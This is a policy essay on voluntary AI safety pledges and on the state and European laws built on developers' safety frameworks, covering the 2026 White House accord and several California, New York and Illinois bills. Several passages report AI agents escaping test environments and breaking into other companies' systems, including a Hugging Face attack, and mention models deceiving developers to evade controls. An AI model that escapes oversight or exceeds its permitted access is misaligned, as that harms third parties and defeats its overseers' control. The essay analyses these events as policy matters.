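Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, drew a harsher conclusion, saying that companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so." That goes too far, because a company that drops its promise to stop may still decide to stop, as OpenAI did in September 2026 when it withheld a new model over safety concerns. But it can also decide not to, and the Future of Life Institute found few people inside the companies with the power to overrule that decision. OpenAI's leadership could override the company's own Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, it was unclear which internal body, if any, could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. The original promises would also have depended on the company leaders they were meant to restrain.

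The pause pledges had some force. Four companies weakened or removed theirs, which suggests that they expected the pledges to restrict them. The pledges also went beyond what the companies would have done anyway, since businesses do not normally stop work on a profitable model.

The third meaning is harder to dismiss. A company that uses pledges to forestall a law would be expected to drop them once a law became less likely, and these companies weakened theirs while the federal government was withdrawing from AI regulation. But competition between developers was also growing, which would have pushed even a sincere company to do the same. Whatever the motive, legislators who saw less need for a law in 2024 because the leading developers had promised to stop if their systems became too dangerous would have been relying on a promise that was gone two years later.

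### The best case for pledges

Pledges can be secured faster than laws, an advantage their critics usually understate. The White House got its eight commitments two months after Altman's testimony, while Congress had still not passed a law on the same issues more than three years later.

Voluntary pledges also let people try out a rule before it becomes compulsory. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, argues that it is hard to write good rules for harms that nobody has studied well. As a warning, he cites the National Environmental Policy Act, whose full reviews have sometimes taken more than four or five years and have delayed clean energy projects. Airlines, by contrast, adopted technical standards through their own associations before regulators built on them. Similarly, AI developers adopted safety frameworks voluntarily before lawmakers in Europe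 and several American states wrote them into law.

A pledge can spread beyond the companies that first made it. By the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 had all published frameworks, though neither xAI nor G42 had signed the White House commitments. Some of the frameworks were weak, but a developer without one now had to explain why it had none.

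Defenders of voluntary pledges argue that courts may enforce them indirectly, for example through negligence law. Judges and juries often decide what reasonable care requires by looking at what similar companies do. Once most leading developers test whether their models can help someone make biological weapons, a developer that skips the test and causes harm has a weaker defense in court, even if it never made a pledge. This gives careless companies a reason to copy careful ones, although a court can hold a company liable only after someone has suffered harm and can trace it to that company.

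The other way is through laws against deceiving customers. The Federal Trade Commission has long treated a false privacy promise as a deceptive practice. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated an earlier order about such promises. The same principle could apply to an AI developer that told customers an outside expert had tested its model when nobody had. A vague promise is much safer for the company because no one can prove it false. The law also generally lets a company openly withdraw a promise before breaking it, so it would have been little help against the rewriting of the pause pledges.

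Developers can change their minds, which is also the weak point in the rest of the defense. After staff protests in 2018, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It removed the promise in 2025, citing competition and world politics. Wildeford accepts that the change may have been right and that flexibility is an advantage of pledges. He concludes that pledges are a good first stage but that governments will probably have to replace them with binding rules. He also doubts there is time for the slow route that aviation took, because AI improves much faster than aircraft did and some of its failures might be impossible to recover from.

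### The White House accord of September 2026

The next large pledge followed a summer in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from test environments and broke into other companies' systems. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred name for AI, with six executives: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. Microsoft and Palantir sent representatives to the White House meeting, according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026), but neither company's leader signed.

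The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text at length. Each company agreed to take four steps:

1. Monitor its models during training and use for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical threats, and make sure that they do not break into computer systems.
2. Give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
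3. Work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, who assesses the same controls.
4. Appoint an independent committee of the board of directors to receive the reports and oversee the repairs.

The companies will also meet to agree on standards. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord and suggested a committee of about ten people might watch over it. But the accord has no legal force. Asked whether it was binding, Trump replied, "I think it's morally binding," according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*. House Speaker Mike Johnson called it a statement of principles.

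Sanger thought the accord closely resembled the Biden pledge of 2023 but went further, because the companies would embed outside experts with the power to raise an alarm. The third step does not require this, since it mentions only an auditor or evaluator, who could visit once a year. Altman and Amodei had promised embedded evaluators separately, earlier in September. The accord requires less disclosure than the 2023 pledge, in which the companies agreed to publish their models' limitations and safety tests. None of the accord's four steps requires them to publish anything.

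The Los Angeles Times columnist Michael Hiltzik called the accord a pure endorsement of self-regulation, with no mention of government oversight. He thinks industries ask to help write rules so they can weaken them. He compares them to Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive, who asked Congress in 2022 to put his industry under a small, underfunded regulator instead of an aggressive one. Gary Marcus read the accord as a refusal to be regulated. He also complained that it gave the public no voice and did not mention slowing down, which several of the same companies had called for two weeks earlier.

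The accord's third step is the most open to the charge of doing nothing. An outside auditor will assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended," but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. The chemical industry's audits under Responsible Care had the same weakness. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor or single testing method. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that developers remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Luiza Jarovsky, an AI governance expert cited by Nautilus, points out that the text does not define "alignment" or "robust internal controls."

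The wording is a little firmer than some critics suggest, since the text ends with "each of our companies are committed to doing this." The former government official who objected to the words "believe" and "should" was right about much of the text, but someone could at least check whether a company has hired an auditor and appointed a committee.

Critics also say that the signatories had already taken these steps. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that the companies had already taken or promised some of the measures. The criticism probably doesn't apply to every signatory. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and its experts had advised Meta to set up a way of auditing its safety framework. Keeping the promise would require real changes at those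 two companies, but much smaller ones at Anthropic, which had already committed to outside audits.

One can only guess whether the accord displaced a law. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, defended it as "far better than waiting years for some international agreement that would probably never happen." He is probably right about an international agreement, but Congress could have passed a domestic law without waiting for other countries, and some members had already introduced bills. Such a law had poor prospects in 2026 even without the accord, however, because the president opposed strict regulation and Johnson preferred voluntary commitments. Marcus's reading also fits OpenAI less well than some other signatories, since OpenAI was backing a bill in Congress at the time. The accord itself says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

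The greater danger is that the accord could reduce public support for a later law. In the experiments on voluntary programs, that support fell most when a whole industry joined, and nearly all the leading American developers signed the accord.

The accord does not affect existing laws. Hiltzik quotes Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who says that AI executives talk as if they operated in a legal vacuum, although product liability and negligence law already apply to them. On the day of the signing, a legal nonprofit in California sued OpenAI over a July attack in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The accord may help people who sue over later accidents. Its signatories declared in writing that the controls and audits are "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone," so a company that skipped its audit would have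 trouble persuading a jury that the audit was optional.

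## State and European rules built on companies' own safety policies

The White House accord says its steps might one day become law. By the time its signatories met, three states had already passed laws based on an earlier set of promises, the safety frameworks that developers began publishing in 2023. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 each require large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, but the developers choose most of what it says. California's legislature had first tried a much stricter approach.

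### California's vetoed bill and its replacement

SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations (a hundred trillion trillion) and more than $100 million to train. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the bill would have required developers to have safeguards in place before training began, including a way to shut the whole system down. Developers would also have had to assess each model before release, and could not have released any that posed an unreasonable risk. An outside auditor would have checked compliance, using standards from a new state board.

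If a model caused deaths, injuries or property damage, the Attorney General could have sued for damages and for a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat offense. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for amendments and got several. It then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but stopped just short of endorsing it. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He agreed that California needed safety rules, but objected that this bill left out smaller models that might be just as dangerous and applied strict standards to large ones even when people used them for basic tasks.

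Newsom then asked a group of academics and policy experts for advice, and Wiener based a narrower bill on their report. Newsom signed that bill, SB 53, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law's main duties fall on "large frontier developers", which have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. Their frameworks must cover ten subjects, including how they decide that a model is dangerous, use outside evaluators and protect unreleased weights. SB 53 does not forbid the release of a dangerous model, but it requires these developers to summarize their risk assessments when they release a model, report serious incidents within 15 days and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

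The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the cuts made to Wiener's bill "to address opposition concerns," which makes the effects of lobbying unusually easy to see. The bill lost a requirement for outside audits from 2030, a date the committee had chosen to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, and the revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million. Contractors lost their whistleblower protection, so an outside tester who reports a danger has less protection than an employee. Some kinds of incident now count only if they cause harm.

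The record doesn't show which developers wanted which cuts. The committee listed Anthropic as a supporter and didn't list OpenAI, Google or Meta on either side. Among trade associations, the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright, while TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless amended. OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August 2025, asking California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed Europe's code of practice or a safety agreement with the federal government.

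Anthropic supported SB 53 as amended. Its letter said the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow" and create a level playing field. It also criticized the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates." This is roughly what one would expect from a company that mainly wants its competitors to do what it already does. The letter warned that without the law, developers could face growing incentives to cut back their safety programs to compete. Five months later, with the law in force, Anthropic dropped its own pledge to pause.

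### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act was similarly scaled back. As introduced, it required outside auditors, but an amendment removed that requirement before the final vote, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The version the legislature passed in 2025 still had penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the condition that lawmakers rewrite it. *New York's RAISE Act* (Loring, 2026) explains that the text she signed covered developers based on their computing spending, and that lawmakers had agreed to use a threshold of $500 million in revenue instead.

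Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's rewritten RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027. The maximum penalties are now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes a substantial overhaul that leaves the act close to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says this similarity may make it easier for developers to comply in several states at once.

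Developers did not get everything they wanted. New York requires them to report serious incidents within 72 hours, much sooner than California does. They must also register every two years and pay fees to fund a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that this office can write its own rules, while California's law does not let any agency write rules for safety frameworks. The department may consider further reporting requirements without new legislation.

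Illinois adopted the audit requirement that the other two states had dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, after the state House passed it unanimously and only five senators voted against it. It is the first American law to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). From January 2028, each of these developers must hire an auditor every year. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not tie the fee to the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and must describe any material departure from the law's requirements and judge whether the staff responsible for safety have real authority. The developer must then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

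| Bill | Developers with the main duties | Outside audits | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed, 2024) | Those training models with over 10²⁶ calculations, at over $100 million | Yes | 10% of computing cost, then 30% |
| SB 53, earlier version | Over $100 million in revenue | From 2030 | $10 million |
| SB 53 as enacted | Over $500 million in revenue | None | $1 million |
| RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | Set by computing cost | None | $10 million, then $30 million |
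| RAISE Act as amended in 2026 | Over $500 million in revenue | None | $1 million, then $3 million |
| SB 315 | Over $500 million in revenue | Yearly from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, as Dougherty (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. TechNet objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without any national standard. OpenAI's support is harder to explain because it had fought SB 1047. An OpenAI representative told Illinois senators that it still preferred federal rules, but that three large states with matching laws could create a national standard in practice. SB 315 is also much milder than SB 1047, even with audits, so it is unclear whether OpenAI came to favor regulation or found this bill easier to accept.

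### Why an enforceable promise may become a weaker one

Suppose one developer promises to run twenty safety tests before each release and skips one, while another promises two tests and runs both. Only the first has broken these laws, although its model is probably better tested. Since 2026, a developer that breaks a promise has risked a penalty as well as embarrassment, which gives it a reason to promise less.

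Gallagher works with the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes in developers' safety policies. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, she writes that Anthropic did not use its Responsible Scaling Policy to comply with SB 53. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which defines levels of risk but, in her account, attaches no binding safeguards to them. This vaguer document therefore became the legal standard, while the detailed policy stayed voluntary. The Midas Project is making the accusation, so it is not a neutral judge. But its account is easy to believe, because any careful lawyer would advise a client to keep its enforceable promises short.

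A developer can also change its framework, but California requires it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. On a plain reading, a developer could drop a test on March 1, release a model on March 2 and wait until March 31 to publish the change and its reasons. It could not lie about what it had done, because the law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith.

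The penalty is small for companies of this size. Gallagher puts Anthropic's revenue at nearly $20 billion a year as of early 2026, or about $1 million every 26 minutes. Several violations would cost more, and a public case would do more damage than the fine, but the fine alone would hardly deter a developer that stood to gain a week's lead on a competitor.

SB 53 prescribes little about the content of the frameworks, and its defenders have a reasonable argument for that. Gallagher cites the policy analyst Dean Ball, who thinks it may be a strength because the technology changes too fast for legislators to know the best tests. A statute that listed the right tests for the models of 2025 would already be out of date. Gallagher agrees that legislators shouldn't write the technical standards, but she doesn't want developers to write them either. Her model is financial accounting, where an independent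 board writes the standards under a federal agency's supervision. AI has no similar arrangement.

Illinois' auditors won't solve this problem, because they will mostly check whether a developer followed its own framework. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that a developer could do everything in its framework, pass the audit, and still release something risky. Responsible Care's auditors were in the same position after 2005. The Illinois audits should improve on those in one way, because the public will see at least part of the report. They should also settle arguments about whether a developer did what it promised.

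### Alleged breaches and the first state lawsuit

One of several such disputes began in February 2026, with SB 53 in force, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a "High" rating for cyberattack abilities. Gallagher writes that under OpenAI's framework this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods. It admitted that it had no robust way to measure that ability. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, read the framework and found it unambiguous, but no independent body could settle the dispute.

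The same month, Google released a much-improved version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini model. It scored 84.6% on one reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for the standard model. Google's framework calls for a new evaluation after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the existing evaluation still applied, then that Google had done additional tests and found the model safe to launch. If the second answer is true, Google may have followed its framework but told the public very little about the tests.

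In an older case, xAI set a rule in August 2025 against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a particular honesty test. A week later it released a model that lied 71.9% of the time on that test. xAI argued that the rule did not apply to a model for writing code. SB 53 was not yet law, so the state could not have acted under it.

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the July attack on Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened an investigation and subpoenaed the company in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from its experimental models, told the public that it kept the models under constant oversight, and missed signs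 in the weeks before the attack that its agents had already escaped. Bonta wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the risky practices. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major developer has identified, and that the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

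No court has tested these allegations. The complaint's title page cites California's statutes on unfair competition and public nuisance, both much older than SB 53. The unfair-competition law lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes, so SB 53 may still play a part in the case.

SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the attack by hundreds of its agents on Hugging Face. Most of the incidents that a developer must report involve death, injury, or harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion, and the break-in apparently caused none of these. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, but only if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe, which OpenAI could dispute for years. Lobbying in 2025 helped produce this gap, since Wiener narrowed the definition that year to incidents that cause harm.

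OpenAI asked California to close part of this gap. In August 2026 it called for an amendment requiring developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for attempts to get past another company's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Engadget calls this a reversal because OpenAI opposed the bill in 2024, but that must have been SB 1047, as SB 53 did not exist until 2025. OpenAI proposed the amendment after the attack, when it was tightening its own monitoring anyway. The amendment is sensible, even though it would have required little extra work from OpenAI and made its competitors do the same monitoring.

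### Europe's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, and a code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way to meet them. The European Commission appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting, and about a thousand companies, researchers and campaign groups took part. The safety chapter covers only the most capable models. Signatories agree to write a safety framework and follow it, as developers must under the American laws, but the chapter is more specific about what the framework must cover. It lists risks that every signatory must assess, including loss of control, and calls for outside evaluation in many cases.

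Companies wanted a shorter code and more time. Just before the code's publication, more than forty European executives, including the head of Mistral, asked the Commission to delay parts of the AI Act for two years. Mistral still signed the code, as did OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act.

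Meta still has to obey the AI Act but must show its compliance in other ways. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. For a company with $20 billion in sales, the maximum fine would be $600 million, compared with California's $1 million per violation.

### Do the thresholds protect small rivals?

The charge that safety laws lock out small competitors does not fit the three state laws well. A company has no duties under them unless it trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. If it does but earns less than $500 million, it must report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and publish a short report listing such things as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. In California, the $1 million penalty applies only to large developers. A new company could raise billions from investors and train a frontier model,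 and still have only these lighter duties until it earned $500 million.

The lobbying also doesn't fit that theory well, since Anthropic's letter praised the exemption for small companies. TechNet and two other trade groups objected to the exemption, pointing out that the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown what a small developer could build. Newsom's expert group had made the same point and advised against thresholds based on a company's size. But the trade groups also asked for lower penalties and a 60-day period to fix mistakes, so they were probably trying to weaken the bill rather than extend its costs to startups.

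The laws could still hurt smaller companies in less direct ways. A developer just over the threshold has the largest compliance burden relative to its size. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify as auditors in Illinois at first, and the largest developers may hire them early. The thresholds may also be lowered. SB 53 states that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks that require further legislation, and from 2027 a state agency will recommend changes to the law's definitions each year.

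Open models are a harder case because anyone can download and adapt them. Under California's SB 53, a startup that adapts one does not seem to become a frontier developer unless its own training passes the limit. The original developer has more to worry about, because it can't supervise the copies. The trade groups asked for a clause ending the original developer's duties once an unrelated company had substantially modified the model, but the final law has none. A cautious developer might release fewer open models, which would hurt the small companies that build on them. But the law gives developers only a weak reason to do so, because they can describe in their own frameworks what they will and won't do about copies.

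### Capture and campaign money

Research on regulatory capture in AI policy points more to weak rules than to rules that exclude competitors. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy. The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favored some goals over others. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, and ten mentioned industry influence on academic research. The interviews record what experts suspect and cannot measure how much industry influence changed any law.

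Later evidence is more concrete. In 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, complained that developers had their own workshops with the drafters of Europe's code, while other participants had less access. The California committee's list of amendments is stronger evidence because it compares the bill before and after the changes. It also shows that the word "capture" only partly fits, since the companies most affected by SB 53 still gained new duties.

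Developers and their investors have since put money into elections on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a political action committee that favors a single national rule over separate state rules, announced that it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and Brockman's wife, Anna. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it had given $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safety rules. Meta has funded its own political committees for state elections.

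On these early figures, the side opposing state laws had about six times as much money as Anthropic gave the other side, although both groups have other donors and kept raising money. Anthropic's gift is better evidence of its motives than its letters to legislators, because the money would help elect people who might later regulate it more strictly than it would like. Brockman's donation was personal, but it is awkward for OpenAI because in the spring of 2026 the company's staff were telling Illinois senators that the states could lead on AI safety, while Brockman, its president, was a main funder of a campaign to stop the states from doing so.

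## Liability protection in exchange for safety reports: Illinois and California

In the spring of 2026, while Illinois legislators were working on the audit law SB 315, the state Senate was also considering a bill that would have protected AI developers from lawsuits over the worst disasters. OpenAI testified in favor of it. Companies rarely admit that they support a safety rule because of the legal protection attached to it, so the bill's text and OpenAI's conduct once the protection ran into trouble are some of the best evidence about that motive.

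### The shield in SB 3444

State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), on February 4, 2026. The bill covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations or more than $100 million of computing. It would have exempted such a developer from paying damages to victims of a "critical harm" if the developer did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly, and if it had published a safety protocol, followed the protocol until the model's release, and published a report on the model's test results.

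A critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. It had to result from someone using the model to make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model acting with no meaningful human intervention and doing something that would be a crime if a person did it.

The shield mainly ruled out negligence claims. Recklessness is worse than carelessness, and usually means that someone knew of a serious risk and ignored it. Suppose a developer tests whether its model can help people make a virus, but designs the test so carelessly that it misses the danger, and an attacker then uses the model to kill 200 people. Under ordinary law, the families could sue the developer for negligence. Under SB 3444, they would have had to prove that it knew of the danger or deliberately ignored it. The threshold also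 meant, oddly, that a negligent developer could owe damages if its model injured 99 people but not if it injured 100.

The reports would have been easy to write. The protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of subjects such as testing and security, including "whether and how" the developer used outside testers, and a developer that used none could have met that requirement by saying so. It could also have redacted trade secrets and proprietary information, and the bill did not assign anyone to check the rest. A developer could have skipped both documents for a new model if it did not expect the model to differ materially from one it had already evaluated.

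A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify if it agreed to follow Europe's code of practice or let a federal agency test its models. OpenAI had asked California to accept the same two alternatives in August 2025. SB 3444 followed OpenAI's preferences closely, though that doesn't prove OpenAI drafted it. Compliance with another state's similar framework would also have counted, so a developer that already obeyed California's SB 53 might have gained the shield without extra work.

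### OpenAI for the bill, Anthropic against it

Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI's global affairs team told Illinois legislators that the country needed federal regulation to avoid "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements". PPC Land (2026) reported that she thought state laws could still be useful if they moved toward a common federal system. *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that such bills reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. In these statements, neither Niedermeyer nor the spokesperson explained why victims should lose the right to sue for negligence. A bill with the same safety reports but no liability shield would have served both of OpenAI's stated aims.

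OpenAI had proposed a comparable exchange a year earlier, in a March 2025 submission to the White House, which was collecting ideas for a national AI plan. Developers who cooperated voluntarily with the federal government would get relief from state AI laws. OpenAI was asking for preemption, which can also reduce a developer's liability because some state bills create new grounds for suing. California's SB 1047, for example, would have let the Attorney General sue for damages.

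Anthropic opposed SB 3444, although the bill's liability shield would have protected it too. Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's state and local government relations, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). That exaggerates a little, because developers would still have been liable if they were reckless, or if their negligence caused a smaller disaster.

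Anthropic supported a different bill, SB 3261. Munis reports that it would have required developers to publish a plan for public safety and child protection, and would have set up a system for reporting incidents that could kill or seriously injure 50 or more people. It would also have made developers liable if their models caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress. An Illinois House bill by Representative Daniel Didech, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, also required such a plan, along with outside audits. Didech later sponsored SB 315.

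Anthropic turned down protection for itself, so it probably doesn't support safety laws mainly to get protection. But it gave up little, because few people expected SB 3444 to pass, and turning the protection down made it look better than its main competitor. SB 3261's liability for harm to children would probably also have cost OpenAI more, since ChatGPT has far more young users than Claude. Anthropic's support for SB 3261 is therefore consistent with both sincere concern about children and a wish to raise a rival's costs.

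Legal experts mostly sided with Anthropic on the liability shield. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that a company engaged in highly dangerous activity usually has to pay for the harm it causes, whatever its state of mind, a rule lawyers call strict liability. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase developers' liability, called SB 3444 "pretty indefensible" because it offered near-total protection in return for a very weak requirement.

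### How the shield failed

Even the bill's sponsor, Cunningham, wrote to Politico in April that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief, PPC Land reports. By then, the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that opposed the shield, had polled people in Illinois and found that 90% were against exempting AI companies from liability. People are likely to oppose an exemption when asked about it alone. Opposition might have been lower if the question had mentioned the safety reports, but a majority in favor would still have been very unlikely.

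In May OpenAI changed its position. Niedermeyer told the state Senate in writing that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444", according to a Transformer article that Miller (2026) reproduces in *It's just a bill*. The article also quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who had called the bill a contender for the worst state AI bill of all time.

The Senate extended the bill's committee deadline three times. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), the bill went back to the Assignments Committee, where it had started, on May 22, the day the last extension ran out. Dougherty reported that Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 six weeks later. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, only the Attorney General can enforce SB 315, so victims can't sue a developer for breaking it.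 They can still bring ordinary negligence claims.

OpenAI therefore supported a law with more duties and no shield. A company that wanted only the shield would not have done so, so OpenAI must have had other reasons for wanting a law in Illinois, such as rules that matched those of California and New York. It may still have wanted the shield, because it disavowed the provision a month after the sponsor had predicted its removal, when further support would have brought only bad publicity.

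### California's offer of protection for certified products

State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in California in February 2025, offering a similar exchange that required more than a published report. Under the bill, the state Attorney General would choose private organizations to write safety standards and certify AI products that met them. Certification was voluntary, but McNerney's office said developers who earned it would be eligible for "certain legal protections."

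Those protections were very broad at first. Under the March 2025 version, a company could have defeated a lawsuit over injury or property damage by showing that the AI product was certified at the time, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). The only exception was intentional misconduct, so the bill would have protected even a reckless company. It set no minimum number of victims, and it covered both the developers and the users of a certified product, if they were companies.

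In its analysis, the committee gave the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and sends the cars out anyway. If one of them killed a pedestrian, the family could not recover damages from the company or the developer. The committee also warned that a company would have a reason not to investigate a certified product, because what it learned might later help prove intent.

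The certifiers had their own conflict of interest. Developers could choose among them, so a certifier could attract customers by lowering its standards. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier and told the committee that only a handful of other organizations were likely to qualify. The bill required the Attorney General to consider each applicant's independence from the AI industry, and let him revoke a certifier's status if a product the certifier had approved caused significant harm. But each certifier would have audited its own independence, and the Attorney General could not have changed the certifier's plans.

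Technology trade groups opposed SB 813 despite the legal protection it offered. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce complained that the bill kept industry out of the certifying organizations, and the Chamber added that terms such as "heightened care" were too vague. The Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent people who sue companies, objected to the protection itself. They argued that a company could already tell a court it had met a good safety standard, and that the court should remain free to decide the standard was inadequate.

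McNerney agreed to weaken the protection at the committee's hearing in April 2025. Under the new version, described in the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), certification would create only a presumption that the developer had taken due care, which victims could overcome with contrary evidence. The change was substantial, because people who sue for negligence already have to show that the defendant was careless. A presumption that any contrary evidence can overcome adds little to that burden, although it might impress a jury.

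The presumption then disappeared too. The January bill summary in the California Senate Rules Committee's *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) doesn't list it, although the cost estimate still mentions a presumption, probably left over from the year before. By then TechNet was complaining that the bill "lacks clear incentives." In July the bill's author agreed to add a sentence about what an audit would mean in court, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026). That sentence is in the law Governor Newsom signed on September 9, 2026.

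| Version of SB 813 | What a certificate or audit does in a lawsuit |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Defeats the claim, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Creates a presumption of due care that evidence can overcome |
| January 2026 | The bill's summary lists no protection |
| As signed, September 2026 | Counts as relevant evidence but does not decide the case |

### What California enacted

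The bill text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) contains no safe harbor. In a suit over harm from an AI system, an audit under the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action." A developer can tell the jury about its audit, but the jury can decide the audit wasn't good enough. The Consumer Attorneys said courts could do something close to this without the bill. Failing to meet one of the standards does not by itself make a developer liable, but victims can presumably still cite the failure along with other evidence of carelessness.

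SB 813 doesn't require any developer to hire an auditor. By January 2028 a state agency must decide how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations," and it must consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. Earlier in the summer, the bill included a seven-member commission to write safety standards. The Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough about every industry that uses AI, and the final law has no commission. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes the law as a voluntary, flexible framework.

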